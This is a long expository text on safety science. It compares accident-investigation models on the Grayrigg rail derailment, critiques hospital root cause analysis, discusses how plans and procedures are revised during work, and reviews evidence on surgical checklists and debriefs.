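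The reconstruction is limited because whoever carries it out knows about the derailment, and looks up those three reports only because of it. A stricter test would be to give the file, without its ending, to a colleague who, like Fischhoff's uninformed group, does not know the outcome. Such a colleague is hard to find for an accident that made national news, and the file would still contain only what the investigators thought worth collecting. Reconstruction also cannot settle whether a decision was poor, because almost any act looks reasonable with enough context.

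### What investigators look for

Investigators also differ in their accident model, meaning their assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them relied on complex linear models, in which several causes combine along a path to the accident. It argues that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model, and that these causes then become the list of problems to fix. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, adds that people who use investigation methods can rarely see the models behind them.

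The study covered manuals, not investigations, so it shows what investigators learn to look for. It is plausible that they then find it, but this is an inference. People also do not reliably correct a bad model after an accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have proved safety theories wrong, but that people later explained the same accidents as examples of an existing theory.

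### Dominoes and five whys

The oldest model still in common use treats an accident as a row of falling dominoes. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, popularised it in the 1930s. His five dominoes were a person's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Investigators work back from the injury and look for a domino to remove, usually the unsafe act or hazard. They typically recommend retraining, closer supervision or a guard on the machine. At Grayrigg, that could have meant reminding the manager to follow his inspection list.

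The five whys technique also follows a single chain of causes, but traces it further back. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) attributes the technique to Toyota, where Taiichi Ohno recommended asking "why" five times about every problem. The investigator treats the fifth answer as the root cause and recommends a way to fix it.

Card shows that the causes investigators find depend heavily on which chain of questions they follow. Suppose a nurse gives medicine to the wrong patient. One team might find that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, that it was missing because a label had jammed and broken the printer, and that the label had jammed because the printer was badly designed. Another team might skip the label jam, ask why the hospital had bought an unreliable printer, and conclude that managers did not think of printers as relevant to safety. A third might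 start with two patients with similar names being in one room and trace the error to a shortage of nurses, an outbreak of norovirus and a culture of "just get the job done". All three chains are correct, and a full diagram of the incident contains 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors.

The Grayrigg report supports at least two chains of causes as well. In one, the rail moved because the bars had failed, nobody saw them failing because the manager forgot the inspection, and he was doing two inspections at once because access to the track was restricted. In another, the bars failed because a joint had loosened and a gap between the rails was too wide. The gap was too wide because there was no clear standard for it, and there was no clear standard because Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, did not fully understand how to maintain these points. A team that followed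 the first chain would change the access rules, while a team that followed the second would write a standard for the gap.

Card also objects to the assumption that the most distant cause is the best one to fix. A barcode reader that blocks the medicine until the nurse scans the right wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer. He would keep five whys for teaching but abandon it in accident investigation. Its defenders reply that the number five is arbitrary and that Toyota used the technique as one part of a longer process. That is a fair defence of Toyota, but hospitals usually teach the technique on its own.

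### Swiss cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organisation's defences, such as training, procedures and physical barriers, as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are weaknesses. Some holes come from managers' long-standing decisions, and others from what Reason calls active failures, such as a forgotten inspection. An accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators who use this model typically recommend repairing a defence or adding another, but Perrow warned that a new defence also adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

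Dekker, Hollnagel and Leveson criticise the Swiss cheese model for suggesting that accidents follow a simple sequence. The model also does not explain what makes the holes line up, and other critics worry that investigators will apply it mechanically and blame everything on senior management. Reason and his colleagues answer that they never intended it as a detailed method of analysis, and that it shows several factors combining, not one event causing the next.

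Others have turned the picture into methods. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses a five-level chart that runs from the events of the accident through individual actions, local conditions and risk controls to organisational influences. Investigators assign a level to each event or condition that increased the risk and draw arrows to show what influenced what.

Underwood made such a chart of Grayrigg and added a sixth level for the regulator. It had few individual actions, among them the missed inspection and the reuse of old nuts and bolts. It had many more local conditions and weak risk controls, such as the short winter days and the lack of a standard for reusing fasteners. Only a few factors were organisational, but one of them, Network Rail's approach to managing maintenance, affected many of the controls below it. The chart did not show why managers had chosen that approach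 or what information they lacked at the time.

### AcciMap

Rasmussen traced how separate decisions combined in the Zeebrugge disaster, and he designed the AcciMap for such cases. He assumed that many people, through their normal efforts to do their jobs, gradually create the conditions for an accident, which a normal variation in someone's behaviour then triggers. An AcciMap has six levels, with government at the top and equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst collects decisions, consequences and background conditions, puts each on its level and links them with arrows. The resulting recommendations tend to concern decisions made far from the accident.

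Waterson drew the map for Grayrigg. It contained just five activities by front-line staff and linked them to decisions higher up, such as the access policies that had shortened inspections. It showed the circumstances of managers' decisions more clearly than the ATSB chart did. But some decisions were hard to place on a level because the official report did not always specify which part of Network Rail's management had contributed. Waterson left the government level empty because the report had no information about it.

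### STAMP and CAST

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, a system stays safe as long as people and machines enforce its safety constraints, the limits on how its parts may behave. Each level in a hierarchy controls the level below it by sending instructions and receiving feedback. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a process model, a picture of the current state of whatever it controls. In the Mars Polar Lander crash, the software's process model was wrong.

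CAST is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. It has nine stages, and Underwood took Grayrigg through eight of them:

1. The analyst names the system and the hazard. Here they were the UK railway and a derailment caused by failed points.
2. The analyst states the safety constraints. The points had to stay within their design limits, and maintenance staff had to correct any defects.
3. A diagram shows who controlled whom, with the instructions and feedback that passed between them.
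4. A timeline lists the events that led up to the accident. At Grayrigg it began with loose bolts that a supervisor found on 1 December 2006.
5. The analyst examines the physical failure, in this case of the stretcher bars.
6. The analyst moves up the hierarchy and asks why each controller's unsafe decisions seemed right at the time. Underwood had to treat Network Rail's management as a single controller because the official report had summarised it that way.
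7. The next question is where communication and coordination broke down. Maintenance teams had received no training in how wide the gap between the rails should be, and the signalling system could not detect that the points had failed.
8. The analyst looks for changes over time. Network Rail had changed a great deal since 2002, but the report did not show whether this had increased the risk.
9. Finally, the analyst makes recommendations. Underwood and Waterson left this stage out because it was beyond the scope of their study.

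A CAST recommendation is typically to restore missing feedback or clarify who is responsible for a constraint. At Grayrigg, it might be to give signallers a way to detect a broken stretcher bar.

### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is the method least like a search for broken parts. It builds on the idea of work-as-done and assumes that success and failure both come from people constantly adjusting their work to the conditions.

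The analyst lists the functions that everyday work requires and describes six aspects of each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time and control. The analyst then works out how much each function normally varies and how variations in several functions could reinforce each other, which Hollnagel calls resonance, and recommends ways to monitor or damp the variation.

Underwood and Waterson mention FRAM but do not apply it. An analyst applying it to Grayrigg might start with the function "inspect the points". Its input is the roster, its precondition is access to the track, its resource is staff, its time is the hours of daylight, its control is the maintenance standard and its output is an inspection record. Short days, few staff and a combined inspection were each ordinary, but together they left the manager little room for a lapse. Because the record was incorrect, nobody rescheduled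 the inspection. The analyst would probably recommend protected inspection time and a separate check of the records. But to do the analysis properly, they would need to know how inspections went in weeks when no train derailed, which accident reports seldom describe.

### Comparing the Grayrigg analyses

| Method | What it brought out | What it left out or could not fill in |
|---|---|---|
| ATSB model | The local conditions and weak controls around a few individual actions | The structure of the system, missing feedback and the context of managers' decisions |
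| AcciMap | Links between managers' decisions and work on the track | Missing feedback and the role of government |
| STAMP, using CAST | Who was responsible for which constraint, and where feedback was missing | Long-term changes, and a simple picture of the whole accident |

Underwood and Waterson conclude that all three methods can be used to examine the whole system, and that the Swiss cheese model remains a workable basis for doing so. The differences in the table are smaller than the academic dispute would suggest, perhaps partly because both analysts worked from the same official report. They could reorganise its facts but could not interview anyone or request other documents. In a live investigation, the choice of method would also affect which evidence people collect, so the results might differ more.

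### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals adopted root cause analysis from aviation and other hazardous industries. *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* reports that most health systems now require it after serious incidents. The term covers many tools, including timelines and five whys.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon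 had chosen it. A rule allowing only one lens in the room would not have prevented the second error either, but a device that compared the lens with the patient's record might have.

Peerally and colleagues object to the name "root cause analysis" because it suggests that there is one root cause to find. Their other criticisms explain why hospital investigators tend to find certain causes and overlook others. Local staff usually investigate, without the training of professional accident investigators, and must finish within 60 days in the UK or 45 in the United States. They also have to keep working with the people they investigate. They may therefore stop at a cause that everyone can accept, and leave out causes that the hospital has no power to change. If a device's manufacturer contributed to the error, the hospital may end up taking responsibility for a problem it cannot fix.

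The recommendations show the same tendency. Most of those reviewed in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care* were about the behaviour of individuals, and the paper classed fewer than 7% as strong or system-focused, such as standardising equipment or simplifying a process. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. The investigators blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and at the nurses' meeting.

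There is a case for keeping root cause analysis. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of mental health services, cites praise for it as a systematic response that staff need not find threatening. The review also reports that investigators rarely find root causes in mental health services, and that critics consider the method unsuitable for suicides. Peerally and colleagues propose reforming it with professional investigators, a proper role for patients and families, clearer rules about blame, and analysis of many incidents together. Analysing incidents together would help most with causes outside the hospital, because a badly designed device is easier to recognise after ten similar errors than after one.

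Most of these problems would remain if investigators changed their accident model. A hospital team that switched to AcciMap would still have 60 days to investigate, the same colleagues and no authority over manufacturers. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) likewise found that investigators' recommendations depend on more than the causes they identify.

### The case against systemic methods

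AcciMap, STAMP and FRAM are called systemic methods because the analyst studies how the parts of a system interact. They take a lot of work. The STAMP analysis of Grayrigg took about twice as long as either of the other two analyses, even though Underwood already knew the method and had a finished report to work from. A newcomer would first have to learn the vocabulary, and a team investigating a new accident would have to gather evidence at every level up to the regulator. Investigators are often under commercial and legal pressure to report quickly, and a slow report can arrive too late to be useful.

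Analysts may also disagree. Underwood and Waterson rated the reliability of AcciMap as low, mainly because there is little guidance on how to apply it, and rated the ATSB model and STAMP as moderate. These ratings are their own judgements, and they settled their differences by discussion. They did not have several people analyse the accident independently with each method. None of the three methods comes with a detailed public list of standard factors, which gives analysts more freedom but makes it harder to compare accidents or identify trends. Simple methods have the same problem, as Card's three chains show, but it is easier to miss because each team sees a single tidy answer.

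The most important unanswered question is whether systemic methods lead to better remedies. Researchers usually test such a method by applying it to a published accident report and asking whether it gives them new insights. It often does, but a longer list of contributing factors does not necessarily improve the remedies, and someone still has to choose which factors to address. The Grayrigg comparison did not test this, because it stopped before the recommendations. The official investigators had also identified Network Rail's poor understanding of its points without using any of the three methods.

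Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) report in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* that everyday pressures at work affect how investigators use even advanced methods. They studied air traffic control organisations, which have such methods and excellent safety records.

Underwood and Waterson suggest the ATSB model for working investigators and STAMP for researchers, who have more time. This is sensible advice for an accident like Grayrigg, where parts broke and checks failed. STAMP is more likely to be worth the extra hours for an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where no part broke.

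## Why must plans and procedures be revised while work goes on?

Most investigations end with new instructions, such as a standard for the gap between two rails or a protocol for choosing a lens. Their writers have to guess the conditions in which other people will use them. Those people then have to work out what the instructions mean in the situation they face, and occasionally whether to follow them.

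### Plans as resources

Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in the 1980s that a plan is only one of several resources people use to decide what to do next, along with what they can see, what they already know and what others tell them. She called this situated action because the details of an action depend on the situation. She compared plans to maps, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to look at it.

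Steiro and Evjemo say in *Learning Embedded in Structures* that safety researchers rarely cite Suchman, although she was one of the first to question how plans relate to practice. For her evidence, she filmed people using a large office photocopier for the first time, often in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they thought was happening. A computer attached to the copier displayed instructions one step at a time, following a plan that its designers had written for each kind of job. Sensors detected a few of the users' actions, such as putting paper in the feeder or closing a cover, but not what the users said, looked at or intended. Each detected action brought up the next instruction.

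Two of the users wanted four copies of a three-page document. They should have loaded all the pages at once, but they loaded one at a time, as people did on older copiers. The sensor registered paper in the feeder, so the copier made four copies of page one, which the users took as confirmation that they were doing it right. They replaced page one with page two and looked for an instruction to continue, but the display showed an instruction to remove the original. The users were stuck because they thought they had just started the second page, while the program treated the job as finished and the sheet as one left in the feeder.

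The plan was correct, and the display showed the instruction to load all the originals. Suchman inferred that the users had ignored it because they thought they already knew how to load a copier. A colleague beside them would have heard one of them say "So it made four of the first?" and corrected them. Suchman filmed beginners because their difficulties reveal work that experienced users do without noticing. Her study is therefore good evidence that a correct plan does not guarantee the right action, but weaker evidence about experts using familiar equipment.

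*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) grew out of work at MIT on building programs that act sensibly. It contrasts two views of how people use plans. On the plan-as-program view, a person follows a plan step by step without interpreting it, as a computer runs a program, so the planner must foresee every detail. On the plan-as-communication view, a plan is more like directions from a friend, and using it involves "continually redeciding what to do".

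Agre and Chapman give the example of the three-block walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. He told people to turn left out of the door, cross Essex Street at the end, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area all found the station. The directions did not mention that Essex Street had no sign at that corner, that a fence would force a detour, or that they would pass a parking lot before the first right. The walkers dealt with all of this when they got there. They could also have taken advantage of something Agre had not foreseen. Agre and Chapman point out that if you are going to the kitchen for a pen and see one on a desk outside the door, it is sensible to abandon the plan and take that one.

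Agre and Chapman's recordings of people playing arcade games together include a rule that went out of date during play. One player told another not to go below a certain line on the screen, because monsters would then come round a corner and attack. Later the players crossed the line. Nobody had withdrawn the instruction, but they all understood that it was now time to go after the monsters. Rules at work seldom lapse so smoothly. The players could all see the same screen, but a night shift may not know why the day shift made a rule or whether the reason still applies.

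### Two ways to fail

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, finds a similar disagreement behind the way companies manage safety. He describes two models of procedures, which managers usually hold without stating them:

| | Procedures as rules | Procedures as resources |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best-planned and safest way to do the job | Guidance that cannot cover every circumstance |
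| What it takes to use one | Recognising the situation and applying the matching rule | Judging whether and how the guidance fits |
| Where safety comes from | People following procedures | People's skill in deciding when and how to adapt them |
| What managers should do | Teach the procedures and enforce them | Find out why practice differs, and train people to adapt |

Some evidence supports the rule-following model. In a study for an aircraft manufacturer, Lautman and Gallimore (1987) identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that pilots may depart from procedure just as often on flights that land safely. Accident counts cannot show whether this is true, because they exclude safe flights. Perrow similarly complained that investigators never visit the plants where nothing went wrong.

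Dekker's best example of routine departures from procedure is aircraft maintenance between flights. A mechanic may have half an hour to fix several faults on an aircraft parked far from the stores, without the right tool. Mechanics improvise, teach each other their methods and keep unofficial notes. The supervisor takes a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but the mechanic signs to say that the job got done despite the shortages. As long as the aircraft keep flying safely, the supervisor has no reason to ask how the work was done.

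People can err by sticking to a procedure as well as by departing from it. Dekker illustrates the failure to adapt with the crash of a Swissair airliner off Nova Scotia in 1998, which killed all 229 people on board. After the crew smelled smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, put off the decision about the fuel and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread until the crew lost control of the aircraft.

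Dekker took this account from a January 1999 newspaper article. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2003 that the fire had developed too fast for the crew to reach the runway, even if they had begun an emergency descent when they first declared a problem. The captain's caution therefore probably did not cause the deaths. The case still illustrates the dilemma, because neither pilot could know how bad the fire was, but it also shows how easily people can mistake a checklist for the cause of a fatal outcome.

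A 1999 accident at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, shows how an adaptation can fail. In the approved process, the uranium solution passed through a tall, narrow vessel whose shape prevented a nuclear chain reaction. To save time, workers mixed the solution in steel buckets, which the company had come to allow. They then went further and poured it straight into a wide tank, without understanding the purpose of the slower step they were skipping. This started a chain reaction, and two of them died from the radiation.

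People get blamed for inflexibility when following a procedure ends badly, and for disobedience when departing from it does. Dekker calls this a double bind. Stricter enforcement does not remove it, because staff who fear punishment will wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and in a fire they may not have time to wait. Whether strict enforcement reduces failures depends on how often the procedure is wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose crews meet 1,000 awkward situations, and the written procedure is wrong in 200 of them. Under strict enforcement, they depart from a correct procedure 1% of the time and stick to a wrong one 70% of the time, giving 8 + 140 = 148 failures. Under looser supervision, the rates are 10% and 20%, giving 80 + 40 = 120 failures. If the procedure is wrong in only 20 of the 1,000 situations, strict enforcement produces about 24 failures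 and looser supervision 102.

On these assumptions, strictness works better where procedures are nearly always right, and discretion works better where they are often wrong. The dividing line would move if one kind of failure were weighted more heavily, as it should be at a uranium plant. Dekker wants managers to reduce both error rates by training people to judge when to adapt. For example, one airline researcher proposed teaching pilots which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded, because they drop some anyway. But Dekker concedes that nobody knows much about how to teach this skill in general, so his advice to companies is supported more by argument than by results.

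### Replanning on a drilling rig

Replanning means changing a plan while people are carrying it out, because the situation no longer fits it. One model, developed for control rooms and similar workplaces, divides replanning into four steps. An incident that Steiro and Evjemo saw on a North Sea drilling rig can illustrate these steps, although they do not analyse it this way. They observed work on the rig for 120 hours over six days. In the incident, two outside companies were working on the drill floor, while the driller and his assistant operated the equipment for them from a cabin.

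1. Someone recognises that the plan and the work have come apart. The driller could no longer tell which part of the drilling programme the two companies had reached. "Are they dancing?" he asked, throwing out his arms. He then pushed the tool further down the well anyway.
2. The team reviews the situation, including whether its members understand it in the same way. Shortly afterwards the driller stopped, called everyone from the drill floor into the cabin, told them he had lost track and asked where they were.
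3. The team repairs the plan and considers what new risks the repair brings. A driller normally runs the operation from the drilling plan, but this one asked the companies to give him direct orders. The planned sequence of work stayed the same, and only the person in command changed.
4. The team coordinates the new arrangement so that nobody is still working to the old one. The supervisor responsible for planning the well had noticed the confusion independently and had told the two companies that one of them must take the lead. Work resumed after a few minutes.

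Nothing went wrong, but it is worrying that the driller moved the tool before he knew what was happening below him. Recognizing a problem is often the hardest step, since there may be no alarm when people merely lose track of each other. Whether people recognize it also depends on who has the plan. The rig's control room operators told Steiro and Evjemo that they had no access to the drilling plan, which made it difficult for them to help.

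On the same rig, the crew met more clay in one well than the plan had predicted, and they worked with engineers on shore to drill around it. The plan helped them see that they needed to depart from it, because it specified how much clay to expect. David Woods, an American engineer who studies how systems cope with surprises, discusses this in *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, a collection edited by Le Coze and Journé. He argues that people need a clear idea of what should be happening to notice that something is abnormal, especially when an expected change has failed to occur.

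Drillers wrote corrections in the daily plan and passed them to the engineers, but complained that these did not always reach the procedures. The drilling superintendent on shore agreed that changes were delayed, because his staff had to assess the risks of each one. That is a good reason to wait, but the engineers did not always explain why they had rejected a suggestion, and a crew that hears nothing back may keep working in its own way.

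Steiro and Evjemo cite Mathilde Bourrier's 1998 comparison of four nuclear plants, which shows how much the way workers change procedures depends on the managers nearby. All four plants often had to adjust their procedures. In the two French plants, maintenance workers made the changes themselves and shared them in a notebook that managers did not know about. In the two American plants, workers who found an instruction unclear told the foreman and asked for a new work order. The American workers had middle managers within reach who could authorise a change, while the French plants had cut such posts, so the difference need not mean that the Americans were more obedient by nature. The American plants could learn from adjustments that worked and had a chance to stop dangerous ones, though Bourrier's comparison does not show that they had fewer accidents.

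### Carrying on regardless

Pilots sometimes stick to a plan after conditions have changed enough to require a new one, for instance by continuing to an airport after a storm has reached it. Researchers call this plan-continuation error. Judith Orasanu and her colleagues at NASA examined 37 airline accidents in which American investigators found that the crew had contributed. The most common decision error was continuing with the original plan despite signs that it should change.

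Crews continue an approach in worsening weather for ordinary reasons. Weather usually worsens gradually, so no single report seems to require a decision. The crew has prepared for one landing and would have to prepare for a different one when it is busiest. Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, and accident files leave out the crews who continued in the same conditions and landed safely.

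Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared the tracks of ordinary flights into Dallas–Fort Worth with weather radar. Many crews flew through storms that others avoided. Crews were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft. Following another aircraft can be reasonable, since an aircraft that has just landed safely is evidence about the storm, but it can also mean that several crews in a row are relying on the judgement of the first.

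Airlines try to settle in advance when a crew should abandon a landing. They specify what speed, height and configuration an aircraft should have at a certain point before landing, and tell the crew to go around if it does not. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, has reported that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that fail these criteria. Most of the rest end in a normal landing, which makes the rule look stricter than it needs to be.

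### How small adaptations add up

Jens Rasmussen, whose AcciMap method traces accidents to decisions at many levels, pictured everyday work as movement within three boundaries. Past one the organisation goes bankrupt, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third an accident happens. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to move the work towards the accident boundary. People notice cost and effort every day but cannot see exactly where that boundary is, so a safety campaign may hold the work back only for as long as it lasts.

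The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process in the years before the Challenger disaster. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When it did, they analysed the damage, concluded there was enough safety margin, and approved the next flight. As damage recurred on flights that returned safely, they came to regard it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers she studied were mostly following NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, not breaking rules, and each decision was only a small step from the one before.

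Drawing on Vaughan and others, Dekker lists conditions that make people more likely to depart from written procedures. Designers may write rules for the worst case, so the rules seem excessive on most days. Managers can measure punctuality and cost, but not how much safety they have given up to improve them. After a while the unofficial method becomes a mark of skill, and newcomers learn it as the normal way to work.

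Past success is the most misleading of these influences. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per job. A crew that uses it on 100 jobs still has about a 90% chance of avoiding an accident, compared with 99% for a crew that follows the rule. The crew can therefore learn very little from 100 accident-free jobs about whether the shortcut is ten times as dangerous.

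Drift can also stay harmless until circumstances change. Steiro and Evjemo describe an argument by Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. In Snook's account, each unit had adjusted its practices to suit itself, which worked while the units could operate separately. The system became vulnerable when they suddenly had to act together, as the original rules had assumed they would. Headquarters responded to the shootdown with new rules in documents several inches thick. If Snook is right, units were likely to drift from these rules too, because most of the rules would seem unnecessary on an ordinary day.

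Defenders of local adaptation might propose openness as the remedy, as in Bourrier's American plants. Openness would have helped at Tokaimura, where a specialist could have explained why the vessel was narrow. At NASA, engineers did record the seal damage and discuss it in formal reviews, but the reviewers also needed to compare each flight with the original design, not just with the previous flight.

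### The case for standard procedures

The history of safety gives good reasons to be wary of too much flexibility. Le Coze and Journé's collection includes an account of how rules came to protect workers and passengers from employers who would otherwise have saved time and money at their expense. One example is a train fire at Meudon, near Paris, that killed 55 people in 1842. Staff had locked the carriage doors after departure, and many passengers could not get out. The railways then stopped locking the doors, a decision it would have been absurd to leave to each guard.

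Surgery provides some of the best-known evidence that a short standard procedure can save lives. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that, among about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7% after the hospitals adopted the checklist.

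Those effects are very large for a list that takes a few minutes. But the researchers compared each hospital with its own earlier results and had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The hospitals had also volunteered, and local teams trained the staff and monitored the outcomes.

Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale by requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist's introduction at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations in total. The rate of death within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

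The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. The estimated odds of death were 9% lower, and the data were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario's patients also had much lower death rates to begin with than those in the 2009 study, so there was less room for improvement. But a benefit as large as the one in that study would almost certainly have shown up.

A likely explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but the researchers had no independent observations of what happened in the operating rooms. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals offers some support for this explanation (Haugen et al., 2015). The trial introduced the checklist to one surgical specialty after another. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the benefit was greatest when teams completed all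 three parts of the checklist.

The checklist probably works when a team uses it properly. This supports standard procedures, and it also fits Agre and Chapman's view of plans. The list makes sure that people who may never have met share certain facts before they start, rather than explaining how to operate. Dekker similarly notes that engineers could automate most items on the checklist that pilots read before landing, but no airliner had a fully automated version when he wrote, because every approach differs in timing and workload.

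### When should a lesson expire?

A lesson from an incident is a plan, since someone writes it down for other people to use later, in conditions that may have changed. Woods contrasts organisations that "plan and conform", which check whether people's behaviour fits the plan, with those that "plan and revise", which also check whether the plan still fits the work. He argues that every plan eventually goes out of date, because growth and new technology create connections that the people who wrote it did not know about. He does not estimate how long this takes, and it must vary a great deal. For example, the rule about carriage doors at Meudon has lasted longer than most drilling plans. The drilling superintendent whom Steiro and Evjemo interviewed on shore described a procedure as a "fresh product" and saw no use in a library of them.

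Anyone who records a lesson should therefore name an owner, state the context and set a date for review. For example, the warehouse whose box fell off a high shelf might ban boxes over ten kilograms from the top shelves. The shift manager would own the rule and have the authority to change it. The record would explain that the shelves are open at the front, that packers load them by hand, and that a heavy box slid off. The manager would review the rule in a year, or sooner if the shelves, equipment or staffing changed.

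Eight months later the company fits raised edges to the shelves and buys forklifts. Heavy boxes are now safer on the top shelves than on the floor, where they block the forklifts' path. A packer who checks the record can see that the reason for the rule no longer applies and knows whom to tell. Without the record, the packers might keep following the rule and cause a collision, or quietly ignore it and conclude that safety rules in general are out of date.

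Reviewing rules takes time, and a company with hundreds of lessons may end up renewing them all without reading them, much as hospital staff can tick off a checklist without doing the checks. A busy manager could also use a review to drop an inconvenient rule after a year without accidents, which is how normalisation of deviance begins. A rule should therefore stay in force until its owner has looked at how people actually do the work and can say what has changed since the incident. A lack of accidents should not count as a change. For a rule that guards against a rare disaster, such as the requirement to use a narrow vessel at Tokaimura, the owner should also need the agreement of someone who understands the hazard and does not have to meet the production target.

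## Do incident reviews make later work safer?

Few researchers have tested whether incident reviews reduce later accidents. Many more have tested whether a debrief improves performance on the next task, and it usually does. The evidence is weaker for whole organisations, where a review is one of many things that change after an accident.

### How a debrief works

The modern debrief comes from the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, senior officers used to give their criticism in lectures, which were usually negative, and the Army came to believe this hurt performance. In an after-action review, the leader asks open questions and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened.

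Serou, Sahota and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, list four main questions: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why the two differed, and what people can learn from it. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, adds an opening on ground rules and a discussion of what went well. At the warehouse where one exit stayed shut during a fire drill, the debrief might go like this:

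1. The shift leader says that the purpose is to make the next evacuation better, and that nobody will get into trouble for what they say.
2. She asks what was supposed to happen. The packers agree that everyone should have left by the nearest exit within three minutes.
3. She asks what did happen. It took five minutes, because the packers at the east end found pallets against their door and had to walk back through the building. She asks one of them to talk her through it, and checks the times against the security video.
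4. She asks why. The night shift stacks pallets there when the loading bay is full. She also asks what went well, and learns that the forklift drivers had all parked clear of the aisles.
5. The group agrees on a change. The bay supervisor will find another place for the pallets by Friday, and the next drill will show whether the door stays clear.

*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), likewise tells leaders to reinforce what went well and to avoid blaming individuals for what went badly.

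### What debriefs improve

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results of 31 studies with 46 separate samples. It counted a session as a debrief only if participants took an active part, the aim was to improve rather than to judge, the discussion concerned a specific event, and the information came from more than one source. These criteria excluded coaches telling people how to improve and people keeping diaries. The average session lasted about 18 minutes.

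The studies measured performance through simulator scores, hospital records, experts' ratings and sometimes people's ratings of themselves. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli converted each result to Cohen's d:

d = (average with debriefs − average without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, so d expresses the benefit relative to the ordinary differences between people. The average d across all samples was 0.67.

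Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%. Their percentages match a change in percentile rank rather than output. At d = 0.67, the average person who had debriefs does better than about 75% of those who had none, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. If packers load an average of 100 boxes an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.67 would raise the average to just under 107 boxes, not 125.

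The reported average is also probably a little high. Three studies found very large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli could not explain why. Without these studies, the average falls to 0.54. Studies with objective measures averaged 0.58, compared with 1.07 for those that relied on subjective ratings. Many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. Even so, an effect of 0.5 or 0.6 is large for a conversation that takes less than 20 minutes.

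Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an effect size of d = 0.79. That figure combines several kinds of training outcome, which QIC-WD lists as attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence), knowledge, processes (such as teamwork) and task performance. It therefore doesn't show how much debriefs improve task performance alone, since a nurse can come out of a debrief more confident but no better at the procedure.

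The two analyses disagree about how to run a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, who had more studies, found that teams did best when they led their own debriefs. They also found that an objective record such as a video helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli saw little difference. More structure improved debriefs in the military but not in healthcare. A team without a trained facilitator therefore has no good reason to wait for one, though it should use a recording if there is one.

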